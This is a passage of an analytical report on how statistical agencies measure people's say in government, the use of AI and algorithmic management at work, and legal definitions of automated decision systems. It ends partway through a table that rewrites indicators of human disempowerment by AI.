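The latest results cover only the first question, in 83 countries, and some of the data may be ten years old. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) reports that less than half of people worldwide believe they have a say in what their government does. In Europe and North America the share is about a third, among the lowest of any region. In 37 high-income countries, 27.3 percent of women and 32.6 percent of men felt they had a say.

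These figures do not show that Europeans have less influence over their governments than people elsewhere, since Europeans may expect more or feel freer to complain. Even within one country, people's beliefs about their influence can differ from the influence they have. If a city used a chatbot to answer every complaint promptly and sympathetically but never changed a decision as a result, residents might feel more listened to, which would raise the indicator. Conversely, a voter whose party has just won a close election may have helped to decide it and still feel ignored.

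A companion indicator, 16.7.1, records who holds positions in parliaments, the public service and the courts. People aged 40 and under hold 19 percent of parliamentary seats, although they make up 64 percent of the world's population (a figure that includes children). Like the coalition counts that Moon and Boudreaux propose for AI, this indicator covers formal positions and can miss who really decides. The United Nations warns that proportional representation does not guarantee equal power. A direct measure of influence would have to compare what different groups wanted with what the government did, and neither indicator makes that comparison.

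People's belief about whether they have a say in government is still worth measuring, because research cited by the UN links it to trust in government and to voting. People who think they have no say may stop voting, which would reduce their actual influence.

Both indicators cover only public institutions. A warehouse worker could truthfully report having a great deal of say in government even if a computer program sets all of their shifts.

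### How governance became a field of official statistics

The Millennium Development Goals, which preceded the Sustainable Development Goals, left governance out. As Cabo Verde (2014) explained in a report to the UN Statistical Commission, countries had not agreed on how to define it or who should measure it. In 2002 a group advising the Commission warned that indicators of human rights and good governance would take time. Organisations outside national statistics, including Freedom House, Transparency International and the World Bank, moved faster and published ratings of countries' freedom, corruption or quality of government.

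Statisticians gradually took up the subject too. President Sarkozy's commission, whose advice helped shape Britain's well-being statistics, also recommended that statistical offices measure political voice and governance. African statisticians developed a shared survey on governance, peace and security, and by January 2015 the national offices of Burundi, Cabo Verde, Mali and Uganda had published results.

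In 2014 Cabo Verde's statistical institute proposed an international expert group to develop methods. It argued that national offices had the mandate and expertise for the work and could sustain it. Cuba called the subject new and "sensitive" for statisticians in its statement to the Commission, *Governance, peace and security statistics*. It wanted a thorough debate but also asked to stay in contact with the group. The Commission created the Praia Group, named after Cabo Verde's capital, in March 2015.

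The group was first proposed as one on "governance, peace and security statistics". The recorded reason for shortening the name is that, according to Cabo Verde, the vast majority of those consulted thought peace and security were already parts of governance. The group's secretariat later gave the same explanation in an article for IISD. The group kept both subjects in its work, and its handbook has a chapter on safety and security that covers deaths in armed conflict. The change of name is therefore not evidence that the group was trying to reassure nervous governments, or that neutral wording helps an indicator get adopted.

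In its first report, the Praia Group (2015) also recommended a "focus on advocacy for the measurement of governance". Its steering committee included Saferworld, a charity that works to prevent violent conflict, alongside statistical offices and UN agencies. The rules on impartiality mainly concern campaigning for a particular result rather than for better data, but this kind of language could still cause trouble for a series on AI. The Praia Group had the advantage that a national statistical office had proposed and chaired it.

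The Praia Group's *Handbook on Governance Statistics*, launched in March 2020, divides governance into eight dimensions:

- equality, including freedom from discrimination
- participation in politics and public life
- openness, such as letting people see official information
- justice, both how good it is and who can obtain it
- responsiveness, which includes people's say in government and their satisfaction with it
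- freedom from corruption
- trust in institutions and in other people
- safety and security

Indicator 16.7.2 falls under responsiveness, while voting and holding office fall under participation. The handbook recommends indicators for each dimension but does not set standards or require countries to report anything.

In 2023 the Statistical Commission made governance a separate domain of official statistics, alongside economic and social statistics. *Now is the time to close gaps in governance statistics*, an article from the same year about the Praia Group's work, calls this a turning point. The decision did not require anyone to collect data, but the head of a statistical office can now ask for a budget for governance statistics without first arguing that they are part of the office's job.

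### Definitions from human rights law

To define governance, statisticians have to say what citizens should be able to expect from a state. The Praia Group took much of its answer from treaties. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs directly or through representatives, to vote and stand for election, and to have equal access to public service. The group turned these rights into a list of things statisticians can count people doing, such as registering to vote, sitting in a legislature, campaigning and demonstrating peacefully.

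When the UN human rights office welcomed the proposal for the group, it pointed to the links between definitions of governance and internationally agreed human rights standards (OHCHR, 2015).

Statisticians rely on criminal law in a similar way when they count burglaries. The treaty's assumption that people should take part in government is still a value judgement. But governments made that judgement when they ratified the treaty, so a statistician can apply it without defending a personal theory of democracy. The argument is weaker in countries that have not ratified the treaty.

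Even where it applies, the treaty does not specify how much influence is enough, so it gives no basis for judging whether 62 percent is a good result. Article 25 also gives rights only to citizens, while the survey behind the UN indicator includes all adult residents. A foreign resident who cannot vote may accurately answer "not at all", so the result partly depends on how many foreigners live in the country.

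Human rights law would support only part of a statistical series on human influence under AI. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to take part in "public affairs", which the UN Human Rights Committee interprets broadly to include all aspects of public administration. A statistical agency could therefore cite the treaty if it asked how far elected representatives still control software that decides welfare claims. Article 25 would not support measuring who sets a company's strategy or who chooses the songs people hear.

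### Two new surveys

In November 2021 the Praia Group set up two teams to develop methods for the less advanced parts of the field. Statistics Norway chaired the team on participation, and the statistical offices of Finland and Peru led the one on discrimination. Each team produced a model survey and a guide to using existing records, such as electoral rolls and court files (Praia Group, 2025). Both surveys have a long version and a short set of questions that an office can add cheaply to another survey.

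Writing questions that would work in every country was difficult. Most countries require voters to register, but in 20 to 30 the government does it for them, so a question about registering might make no sense there. About 27 countries have compulsory voting, and some punish people who don't vote. For those countries, the team drafted extra answers that let people say they had justified their absence or were going to, since they might not admit to not voting if the only option were a plain "no".

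Statistical offices tested the drafts mainly through cognitive interviews, in which they asked people how they had understood each question and arrived at an answer, and through field tests and pilots, in which they ran the questionnaire as a working survey. Tests of the discrimination survey showed that many people did not know what "discrimination" and "harassment" meant in law, so the team simplified the definitions and wrote separate questions about unfair treatment and harassment. These changes made discrimination, a legal and value-laden concept, easier to ask about without renaming it.

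The Praia Group counts 26 participating countries, 11 for the participation survey and 15 for the discrimination survey, but five countries tested both, so its lists name only 21 different countries. Seven of the pilots used nationally representative samples. The only European countries were Ireland, Norway and Slovakia, and none of them went beyond cognitive interviews. The surveys have therefore had little practical testing in Europe, where people report some of the lowest levels of influence.

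In the autumn of 2025, the group asked national statistical offices to comment on the surveys and guides, and 48 organisations replied. Of the 36 that reviewed the participation survey, 86 percent thought it measured participation adequately, and 98 percent of the 45 that reviewed the discrimination survey thought the same of that one. These are good results, but the UN has 193 member states, and offices with no interest in the subject had little reason to answer. Unlike the British debate on well-being, this consultation did not ask the general public what to measure.

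In March 2026 the UN Statistical Commission endorsed both surveys and both guides, and supported the continued work of the group, which had asked to continue until 2031. The endorsement gives statistical offices an agreed method but doesn't require them to run either survey.

Offices that do run the participation survey will need to time it carefully. The group designed it for use after an election, ideally within 12 months, whereas the UN wants data for indicator 16.7.2 from the middle of the electoral term. The group's framework for the survey also includes political efficacy, but an office that used the post-election survey to ask whether people felt they had a say would probably get more positive answers than it would two years later.

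### Why few offices produce the figures

When the Praia Group consulted its members in 2020, it found that they were strongly interested in governance statistics but produced few. *Now is the time to close gaps in governance statistics* gives the lack of internationally agreed methods and severe budget cuts as the two main reasons. The handbook offers some support for the first reason, because it found more data collection where guidance was better.

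Other explanations are political. Kercher, Wilde and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Data to Assist in the Prevention and Management of Conflicts*, agree that people see the subject as technically complex, but add that people often consider it politically sensitive because it reveals problems such as discrimination. Wilde, who works for the UN Development Programme, also advised on the handbook, so the technical and political explanations do not come from opposing groups. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, accepted in *Governance statistics in OECD countries and beyond* (2017) that the subject was sensitive but saw no reason in principle for statistical offices to leave it out.

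The choice of indicators can be political. Participants at a workshop on Goal 16 noted that indicators determine what a goal means in practice. *Making them Count* (2016) quotes a government official as saying that "where you stand will shape how you see indicators".

Missing methods and tight budgets do not fully explain the lack of figures for 16.7.2. The Praia Group counted political efficacy among the subjects with better-developed methods, and by 2023 the European Social Survey had been asking the two questions for years. Adding them to an existing survey costs little. Political sensitivity probably played a part, but this is hard to document because a statistical office that fears a minister's reaction can truthfully blame its budget. Sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation either, since methods for measuring bribery are also relatively advanced, even though a bribery survey can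 embarrass a government at least as much as a question about having a say.

Many countries already measured political efficacy in their own way, and UNDP's *SDG 16.7.2* (2022) gives examples of offices that publish such figures. Some offices had reason not to use the UN's questions, because if they changed their wording they could no longer compare new results with old ones. The shortage of figures that can be compared between countries therefore makes official activity look smaller than it is.

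According to IISD's *A Decade Lost* (2025), 56 percent of countries now report on at least one Goal 16 target, up from 23 percent in 2019. But a country could be counted for reporting only its murder rate, without asking anyone about their say in government.

### Canada's substitute

For indicator 16.7.2, Canada reports the proportion of people with high levels of confidence in selected government institutions. The Canadian data page *Indicator 16.7.2* describes this as a proxy for the UN's measure and notes that the data were readily available.

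Confidence in institutions is a defensible substitute for a measure of influence, since research links people's sense of having a say to their trust in government. But the two differ, and the Praia Group's handbook puts trust and responsiveness in separate dimensions. A Canadian may have great confidence in the courts because politicians and voters cannot tell judges how to rule. Another may get a law changed by writing to a member of parliament and still have a low opinion of parliament.

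Canada's figure measures confidence in institutions, which is a different concept from having a say, not a smaller part of it, even though both appear under the same indicator number. The figure could rise while Canadians felt they had less influence, for example if a popular government made quick decisions without consulting anyone.

The UN Statistical Commission emphasized in March 2026 that refinements to the goals' indicators should let countries reflect their own priorities. This makes it easier for countries to take part, but anyone comparing national figures for indicator 16.7.2 needs to check first what each country measured.

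## Official surveys of AI use and algorithmic management

The UN indicator covers people's say in government but not in companies. Statistical agencies already ask companies about AI without using words that imply harm or benefit. Their figures mostly show whether a company uses the technology. Several public research bodies have also asked about software that gives workers instructions, monitors them or sets their hours.

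### Two official measures of AI use

The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which produces new results every two weeks. From September 2023 to October 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services" (St. Louis Fed, *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*). In November 2025, it changed the question to cover "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

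A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. TechInformed notes that reported use almost doubled, so results from before and after the question changed are not directly comparable.

Under the new wording, 17 to 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* reports that by early August the share using AI ranged from about a fifth of the smallest employers to more than a third of the largest.

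The bureau asked extra questions about AI between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper based on the answers, reports that about 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function and that these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. Measured adoption is therefore higher when firms are weighted by employment, but neither figure measures how much of the work AI did. Among the firms that used AI, 57 percent did so in three or fewer functions.

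National statistical offices in the European Union ask businesses with at least 10 employees or self-employed people whether they use AI technologies such as speech recognition, image recognition, text analysis and machine learning. Eurostat publishes the results. In 2025, 20 percent of these businesses used at least one such technology, up from 7.7 percent in 2021. The share ranged from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

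The American and European totals are almost equal, but they don't show that AI is equally common in both places. Eurostat leaves out the smallest businesses, which in the United States are the least likely to use AI. A list of technologies may also prompt managers to report software they wouldn't otherwise have called AI.

Neither agency's wording suggests that using AI is good or bad, but readers often judge it anyway. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) treats higher use as progress. EU policy does too, with a target of 75 percent of businesses using AI, cloud computing or big data by 2030. A series on AI use can therefore serve people who want more of it, just as a series on disempowerment would serve people who fear it. The difference is that Eurostat's question would make equal sense to someone who wanted AI use to fall.

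### Eurostat's item on decisions

One category on Eurostat's list covers technologies "automating different workflows or assisting in decision making", according to the 2024 survey wording quoted in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. TechRound reports that this was the most common type of AI in 2023, used by 3 percent of businesses. By 2025 the most common type was text analysis, at 11.8 percent.

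Spain's statistical office, INE, publishes the category by company size, with 44 percent for companies with 50 to 249 employees and 54 percent for larger ones. These are apparently shares of the companies that already use AI, since they are far too high to be shares of all Spanish companies.

Eurostat's category is the closest that either official survey comes to measuring human influence, but it falls short, partly because it combines automating workflows with assisting decisions. A wholesaler whose software files invoices would give the same answer as one whose software recommends which employees to dismiss. "Assisting" implies that a person still makes the decision, but the category doesn't show whether that person reads the recommendation, has time to question it or ever rejects it. A company whose software turned away customers without human review could also report this as an automated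 workflow. A rise in the figure could therefore mean that managers were better informed or that they had stopped making decisions.

The survey also leaves out many of the organisations whose decisions matter most to individuals. In 2024 it covered manufacturing, construction, trade, transport and most business services, but not banks, insurers, hospitals, schools or government offices. It would not, for example, record a bank's use of software to refuse mortgages.

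### Surveys of software that directs work

Algorithmic management is researchers' term for the use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, defines it as the use of "computer-programmed procedures to coordinate labour input in an organisation".

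The main international surveys on the subject come from public bodies that are not statistical agencies, so their results are research rather than official statistics. These bodies are freer than statistical agencies to recommend policies, and none of them has to keep asking a question as part of a country's regular statistical programme. Their status does not make their samples worse.

Eurofound, an EU agency in which governments, employers and unions take part, runs the European Working Conditions Survey. For the 2024 edition, interviewers spoke face to face with 36,644 randomly selected workers in 35 countries, according to Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* (2025). They met workers at home or in a neutral place, never at work, where people might hesitate to describe how closely their employer watches them.

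Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (October 2026) reports that 19 percent of employees in the EU said a computer program monitored their performance, 18 percent that it allocated their tasks and 10 percent that it determined when they had to work. Interviewers had asked to what extent a program did each of these things.

A survey question about challenging automated decisions comes closer to measuring human influence than anything in the official business surveys. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that 26 percent of workers said a program decided some elements of their work. Just over half of them, or 15 percent of all workers, said there was a clear procedure for disagreeing with an automated decision. The remaining 11 percent had no such procedure or didn't know of one. The answers show whether workers think they can challenge a decision, but not how often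 a challenge changes it.

Between June and August 2024, the OECD surveyed mid-level managers at 6,047 firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. It published the results in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025).

Managers answered questions about 15 practices. Four involved instructions, such as allocating work schedules or assigning clients. Seven involved monitoring workers, including their working time, speed, location, fatigue and the tone of their conversations or emails. The last four were setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard. A firm counted as a user if it had software for any of the 15 practices.

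By this measure, 90 percent of American firms used algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. The OECD also found that more than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 practices, while most Japanese firms that used such software used only one type. In the European countries, 69 percent of firms used software to instruct workers and 67 percent to monitor them, but only 35 percent used it to evaluate them.

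*Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, compared these two surveys with two others from the same year: an opinion poll for the European Commission and a survey of workplaces by EU-OSHA, the EU agency for safety and health at work. The table shows their results beside those of the two official surveys.

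| Survey | Official statistics? | Who answers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, US Census Bureau | Yes | Businesses | Use of AI in any business function | 17–20%, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| EU enterprise survey, Eurostat | Yes | Businesses with 10 or more people | Use of at least one listed AI technology | 20%, 2025 |
| European Working Conditions Survey, Eurofound | No | Workers | A program monitors, allocates tasks or sets hours | 42.3% of EU workers, 2024, as De Micheli and colleagues calculate it |
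| Eurobarometer 554, European Commission | No | About 26,000 people in the EU | Digital tools used in the workplace for any of six management functions | 51.3%, 2024 |
| ESENER, EU-OSHA | No | Workplaces with five or more employees | Automatic allocation of work, or monitoring | 14.5% in the EU, 2024 |
| Employer survey, OECD | No | Managers at firms with 20 or more employees | Any of 15 practices | 79% in four EU countries, 2024 |

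The results for individual countries are harder to reconcile than the averages. In Germany, EU-OSHA found that 16.5 percent of workplaces used algorithmic management, while the OECD found that 78 percent of firms did. Denmark had the highest share of any EU country in the working conditions survey, at 70.1 percent, but a below-average 47 percent in the Commission's poll. De Micheli and colleagues conclude that the surveys don't provide a clear benchmark for how common the practice is.

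Much of the gap comes from definitions. The OECD asked about software that "partially or fully" automates a manager's task, and its definition includes collecting data on workers without processing it. A firm could therefore count as a user if it had a program that only records when people arrive. The OECD acknowledges that this breadth explains its high totals. The OECD also left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, whereas EU-OSHA included workplaces with as few as five, and large firms are more likely to use such software.

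The same survey answers can produce very different figures. Eurofound reported that a program monitored 17 percent of workers, allocated tasks to 16 percent and set the hours of 10 percent, counting people who said this happened "to a large or some extent". These shares add up to 43 percent, so De Micheli and colleagues could have reached 42.3 percent on the same basis only if almost nobody reported more than one practice. They probably also counted people who reported a practice to a smaller extent. Eurofound's 26 percent and their 42.3 percent are both defensible summaries, but a newspaper could use them to support opposite stories.

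Small differences in wording matter too. In the Joint Research Centre's survey of all EU member states, 24 percent of workers had their working time allocated automatically through digital devices, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. That is more than twice the share who told Eurofound that a program determined when they had to work. Some workers who use an app that assigns shifts may still think their manager decides.

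De Micheli and colleagues distinguish software that informs a manager, software that makes a proposal for the manager to approve, and software that acts with little or no human involvement. They judge that most current systems assist managers rather than replace their decisions. The prevalence figures in the table do not separate these levels, although a measure of human influence would mainly need to capture the difference between them.

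### Practices first, judgements later

Parent-Thirion explains in *Measuring Job quality and quality of employment in surveys* that Eurofound's researchers prefer to ask workers about factual knowledge, behaviour and personal experience rather than "subjective feelings and indirect knowledge". They also consult experts and interested groups, and test how people understand the questions. A worker can usually report whether a program sets the rota, but workers with the same rota could disagree about whether they have lost control over their lives.

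The survey also covers health, workload and exhaustion, so researchers can examine whether a practice is associated with better or worse jobs. In the October report, employees whose work was subject to algorithmic management generally had higher job strain, meaning the demands of the job exceeded the support and freedom it gave them. Among people in strained jobs, performance monitoring was associated with more exhaustion and more conflict between work and family. The link between strain and these problems was slightly weaker with automated scheduling and no different with automated task allocation.

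This is a good example of separating a practice from its effects, because the question about the practice stays the same whether it turns out to be harmful, harmless or helpful. But a survey taken at one time, like Eurofound's, cannot establish causes. Employers may monitor warehouse pickers closely because the job was already demanding, in which case some of the strain would have existed without the software.

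Eurofound also asked workers, in matching terms, whether technology had created new tasks in their job and whether it had removed any. Some 43 percent said it had created tasks, and 31 percent said it had removed them. The questions were impartial, but Eurofound lost that benefit by presenting the answers under the heading "Technology is creating more tasks, not destroying jobs". The answers can't support the claim about jobs because the survey covers only people who have work, which excludes anyone whose job had disappeared and who had not found another.

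The OECD asked managers separately about practices, benefits and concerns. Sixty percent of those using algorithmic management software said it improved the quality of their decisions. Nearly two-thirds reported at least one of five listed problems. The most common, reported by 28 percent, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Twenty-seven percent said the software's logic was hard to follow, and the same share said it did not adequately protect workers' health. American managers commonly thought the software reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

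These questions allow both favourable and unfavourable answers. The list of practices is also fairly balanced, because it pairs rewards with sanctions and includes monitoring for safety. But the two-thirds figure sounds more alarming than the individual results, because it includes anyone who reported at least one of the five problems. The larger weakness is that managers answered on behalf of the people they manage. They said the software increased their own autonomy in making decisions, but the OECD did not ask their staff the same question.

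That result suggests that automation can shift influence between people as well as from people to machines. If a supermarket manager uses software to plan every cashier's shifts, the manager may gain freedom while the cashiers lose the chance to bargain over their hours. A national average of "human influence" could stay the same because the manager's gain could offset the cashiers' loss.

### How employers and unions responded

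Employers' groups have objected to legislation on algorithmic management, but their main papers on the subject do not complain of biased survey questions. BusinessEurope's *Algorithmic management at work* (2023), from the main European employers' federation, urged caution about EU action, citing a lack of consistent and robust data and low uptake in traditional workplaces. BDA's *AI at work* (2026), from the German employers' confederation, argued that too many EU laws already covered the field.

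The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) objected that a proposal from a European Parliament committee would cover algorithm-based tools that companies had used for decades. Anyone who finds that scope too wide for a law would probably also find the OECD's definition too wide for a headline statistic. A wide definition makes algorithmic management look normal and in need of rules, whereas EU-OSHA's 14.5 percent would support BusinessEurope's description of low uptake. An official agency would have to choose between such definitions, and neutral wording wouldn't protect it from accusations that it had chosen to please one side.

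The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD welcomed the OECD's figures but wanted stronger conclusions. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) highlighted the finding that 55 percent of American firms monitored the content or tone of workers' conversations and messages, compared with 6 percent in the European countries. The committee's general secretary complained that the OECD "stops short of addressing the fundamental power imbalance" that the technology creates.

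Sixty-three percent of firms said they consulted workers about the software, but TUAC noted that they mainly consulted other managers. A question about whether a firm "consults workers" is neutral, but it has poor construct validity if a firm can answer yes after meeting only with department heads.

The surveys were plainly worded, but they were soon used politically. In December 2025 the European Parliament (2025) listed the OECD survey among the documents behind a resolution calling for EU rules on algorithmic management. The OECD had encouraged this use by calling it "urgent" to examine gaps in policy. A statistical agency that followed the rules on commentary could have published the same percentages, but it could not have said that examining policy gaps was urgent.

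### Demand from economic policy

Statistical agencies will ask companies about AI every year, or even every two weeks, if the questions concern its use. But the surveys don't show that agencies were willing to ask because of that wording, since economic policymakers already wanted the figures. The Federal Reserve, for example, compares the share of firms planning to use AI with the share that later do so, and Eurostat's series helps to track an EU target. Demand from policymakers gave the agencies good reason to start the series, whatever their critics thought of AI.

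These surveys also have no abandoned earlier version to compare them with. The American food survey dropped the word "hunger" after a dispute, so it is possible to see what changed. The Census Bureau's question has only ever measured technology use, and it did not replace a stronger question about machines taking over companies.

The difference between the two groups of surveys is another reason to doubt that wording explains which questions statistical offices adopt. Questions about whether software sets shifts are about as neutral as questions about whether a firm uses AI, and both can be short. Yet AI use has become a regular official statistic on both sides of the Atlantic, while the main international figures on algorithmic management still come from research bodies. The OECD planned to repeat its surveys of workers and employers in 2026 and was inviting new participants. Part of the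 delay may be technical, since a statistical office would first have to decide whether a time clock counts as algorithmic management. But central banks also have a more obvious use for the share of firms that have adopted AI than for the share of workers who can challenge their rota.

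## Rewriting human influence as the use of automated decision systems

Researchers who want official figures on human influence could ask statistical agencies to measure how organisations use automated decision systems, which is closer to what agencies already collect. An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person or an organisation's business. Legislators and officials have defined such systems for their own purposes, so an agency could start from those definitions. But the definitions differ on how much a person has to do before a decision stops counting as automated.

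### How much human involvement takes a decision out of the definition

The concept comes from European privacy law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right to avoid significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" keeps the definition narrow. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* treats processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to escape the rule by having a clerk confirm each refusal. It ruled that a credit agency's score can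 itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Canada's federal government chose a much wider definition. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" when a department makes a decision that affects a client's rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even if the software only summarised a client's file and an officer made the final decision. It does not cover a program that replaces no judgement, such as one that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation clearly sets that age.

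The directive's 2023 version sorted systems into four levels of impact. Systems at the two lower levels could make decisions without human involvement, but a human had to make the final decision at the two higher levels. Canada therefore requires human involvement for some of the systems its directive covers, whereas under the GDPR human involvement can exempt a system from the rule on automated decisions.

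California's privacy regulator narrowed its rules on automated decisions over successive drafts. The 2023 draft covered technology that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", as the National Law Review reported, and the 2024 draft covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. The final rule of 2025 applies only when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to the regulation, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), a business is exempt if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

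California also has a wider definition in its Government Code. A California Senate committee analysis quotes it as covering scores, classifications and recommendations that "assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and materially affect people. The same software can therefore count as automated under one California law but not under another.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when a system's output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people. Someone who gets a bad result can ask for a human review, where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to override the decision, and must consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output".

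Suppose that a program scores 200 job applicants. A manager carefully reads the 20 applications with the highest scores and hires one person.

| Definition | Does it cover the decisions? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not the hire; arguably the 180 early rejections | A person chose among 20, but nobody considered the other 180 |
| Canadian directive, if a federal department is hiring | Yes | The software filtered the candidates |
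| California privacy rule | Not the hire; arguably the 180 early rejections | The manager's review counts as human involvement only for the applications reviewed |
| California Government Code | Yes | The scores assisted a discretionary decision |
| Colorado law | Yes | The ranking affected who could get the job |

The early rejections are an everyday case of what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. A survey with only the question "Who made the hiring decision?" would record that a human did.

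### Registers of government systems

Some governments keep lists of the automated systems they use. The Canadian directive requires departments to publish an impact assessment before they put a system into service, and together these assessments form a public register. California law requires the state's technology department to inventory all high-risk systems that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A statistical agency could use such records instead of paying for a new survey.

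A register counts systems, and one system may make far more decisions than another. A program that screens 200 grant applications a year and one that screens two million visa applications each count as one entry. The number of entries can also rise because departments have become better at reporting.

The gaps are also large. Canada's directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, to national security systems, or to systems that departments acquired before April 2020 and have not significantly changed. California's inventory covers only "high-risk" systems, so someone has to judge a system's risk before it is listed.

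Registers might work better as a starting point for sampling. A statistical agency could select systems from a register and ask each department how many cases the software handled and how many results an officer changed. Canada's 2023 directive named Statistics Canada among the bodies whose experts could review the highest-impact systems, so the agency's staff may already know some of those systems.

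New laws could produce similar records inside companies. From January 2027, Colorado businesses must keep compliance records for at least three years after a decision covered by the state's law, and explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days. California's Senate Bill 951 requires employers to include information about AI in advance notices of mass layoffs if automation wholly or substantially caused the job losses. These records would let companies answer some survey questions from files instead of memory, though they would not measure human influence on their own.

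### A neutral term in a political dispute

The term "automated decision system" describes a tool without implying that anyone has lost anything, but most of its legal definitions come from rules meant to protect people from the tool. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, connects the European right with human dignity because it protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". The Canadian directive is more balanced, aiming both to reduce risks and to make decisions more efficient, accurate and consistent.

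The term now appears in a California bill that has divided employers and unions. Senate Bill 947 is officially titled "Employment: automated decision systems" (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026) but is better known as the "No Robo Bosses Act". It bars employers from relying solely on such systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision with other information. The state's union federation sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version, objecting that it imposed notice requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools".

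The dispute over the privacy rule was largely about the definition. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, a table of replies to public comments, records objections that the definition would still cover ordinary tools businesses had used for decades. Other commenters said that changing "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace" would let companies avoid the rule with minimal human involvement, and that businesses had done this to get around New York City's law on hiring software. The agency rejected both arguments. A comment letter on an earlier draft, also published by the agency, argued that the broader wording would regulate human decisions under a power to regulate automated ones.

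In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems, which had not yet taken effect, with one on "automated decision-making technology". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law also dropped extensive requirements for risk management and impact assessments, after industry pressure and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. Because the state narrowed the law as well as changing its terminology, the wide support for the new law in the legislature is not evidence that the milder term persuaded anyone.

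A statistical agency that adopted one of these definitions would favor one side of the argument over regulation. The Canadian wording would make automated decisions look common, which would help people who want more rules, while California's privacy definition would make them look rarer. The California definition would also be easy to manipulate. Businesses can stay outside the California rule if they have enough human involvement, as the National Law Review notes. If many of them appointed reviewers who never changed anything and counted them as human involvement, the official figure for automated decisions would fall while people's influence stayed the same.

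Legal definitions can also change too often to support a long statistical series. Britain has replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR with four new articles, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that EU governments agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for amending the GDPR itself. A statistical agency would do better to ask separately what the software does, who approves the result and who can change it. Users could then combine the answers to approximate whichever definition they prefer, and the series would remain usable after the law changes.

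### Three indicators rewritten

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) proposed tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the role of AI in legal processes, policy formation and security. Each of these measures can be relabelled, narrowed or separated.

Replacing "AI" with "automated decision system" changes what the indicator measures. The new term can cover simple programs that follow rules written by staff, as it does in the Canadian directive, but may exclude an AI system that writes a company's marketing plan. The relabelled versions in the table therefore keep the word "AI", which is neutral enough.

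| Original subject | Method | Rewritten indicator | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate decisions | Relabelling | AI's share of major corporate decisions | The full original concept | Nothing, but "major" and "primarily" still need definitions |
| Corporate decisions | Narrowing | Share of firms that use software to decide or recommend in hiring, pricing or purchasing | Facts that a manager can report | Strategy, and whether people still have the final say |
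| Corporate decisions | Separating | For each type of decision: what software does, who approves, who can change the result, how often they do | Different degrees of human control | A single headline figure, and most strategic decisions |
| AI spending | Relabelling | Spending by AI systems without human supervision | The full original concept | Nothing, but "supervision" still needs a definition |
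| AI spending | Narrowing | Value of purchase orders that software places without approval of each order | An amount that a firm can find in its accounts | Financial trading, and purchases that AI agents make for households |
| AI spending | Separating | Value of software's purchases by type of approval, spending limit and who set the limit | Readers' freedom to decide what counts as supervision | A single total, and answers from firms without detailed records |
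| AI in government | Relabelling | Use of AI in law, policy and security | The full original concept | Nothing, but "use" has no unit |
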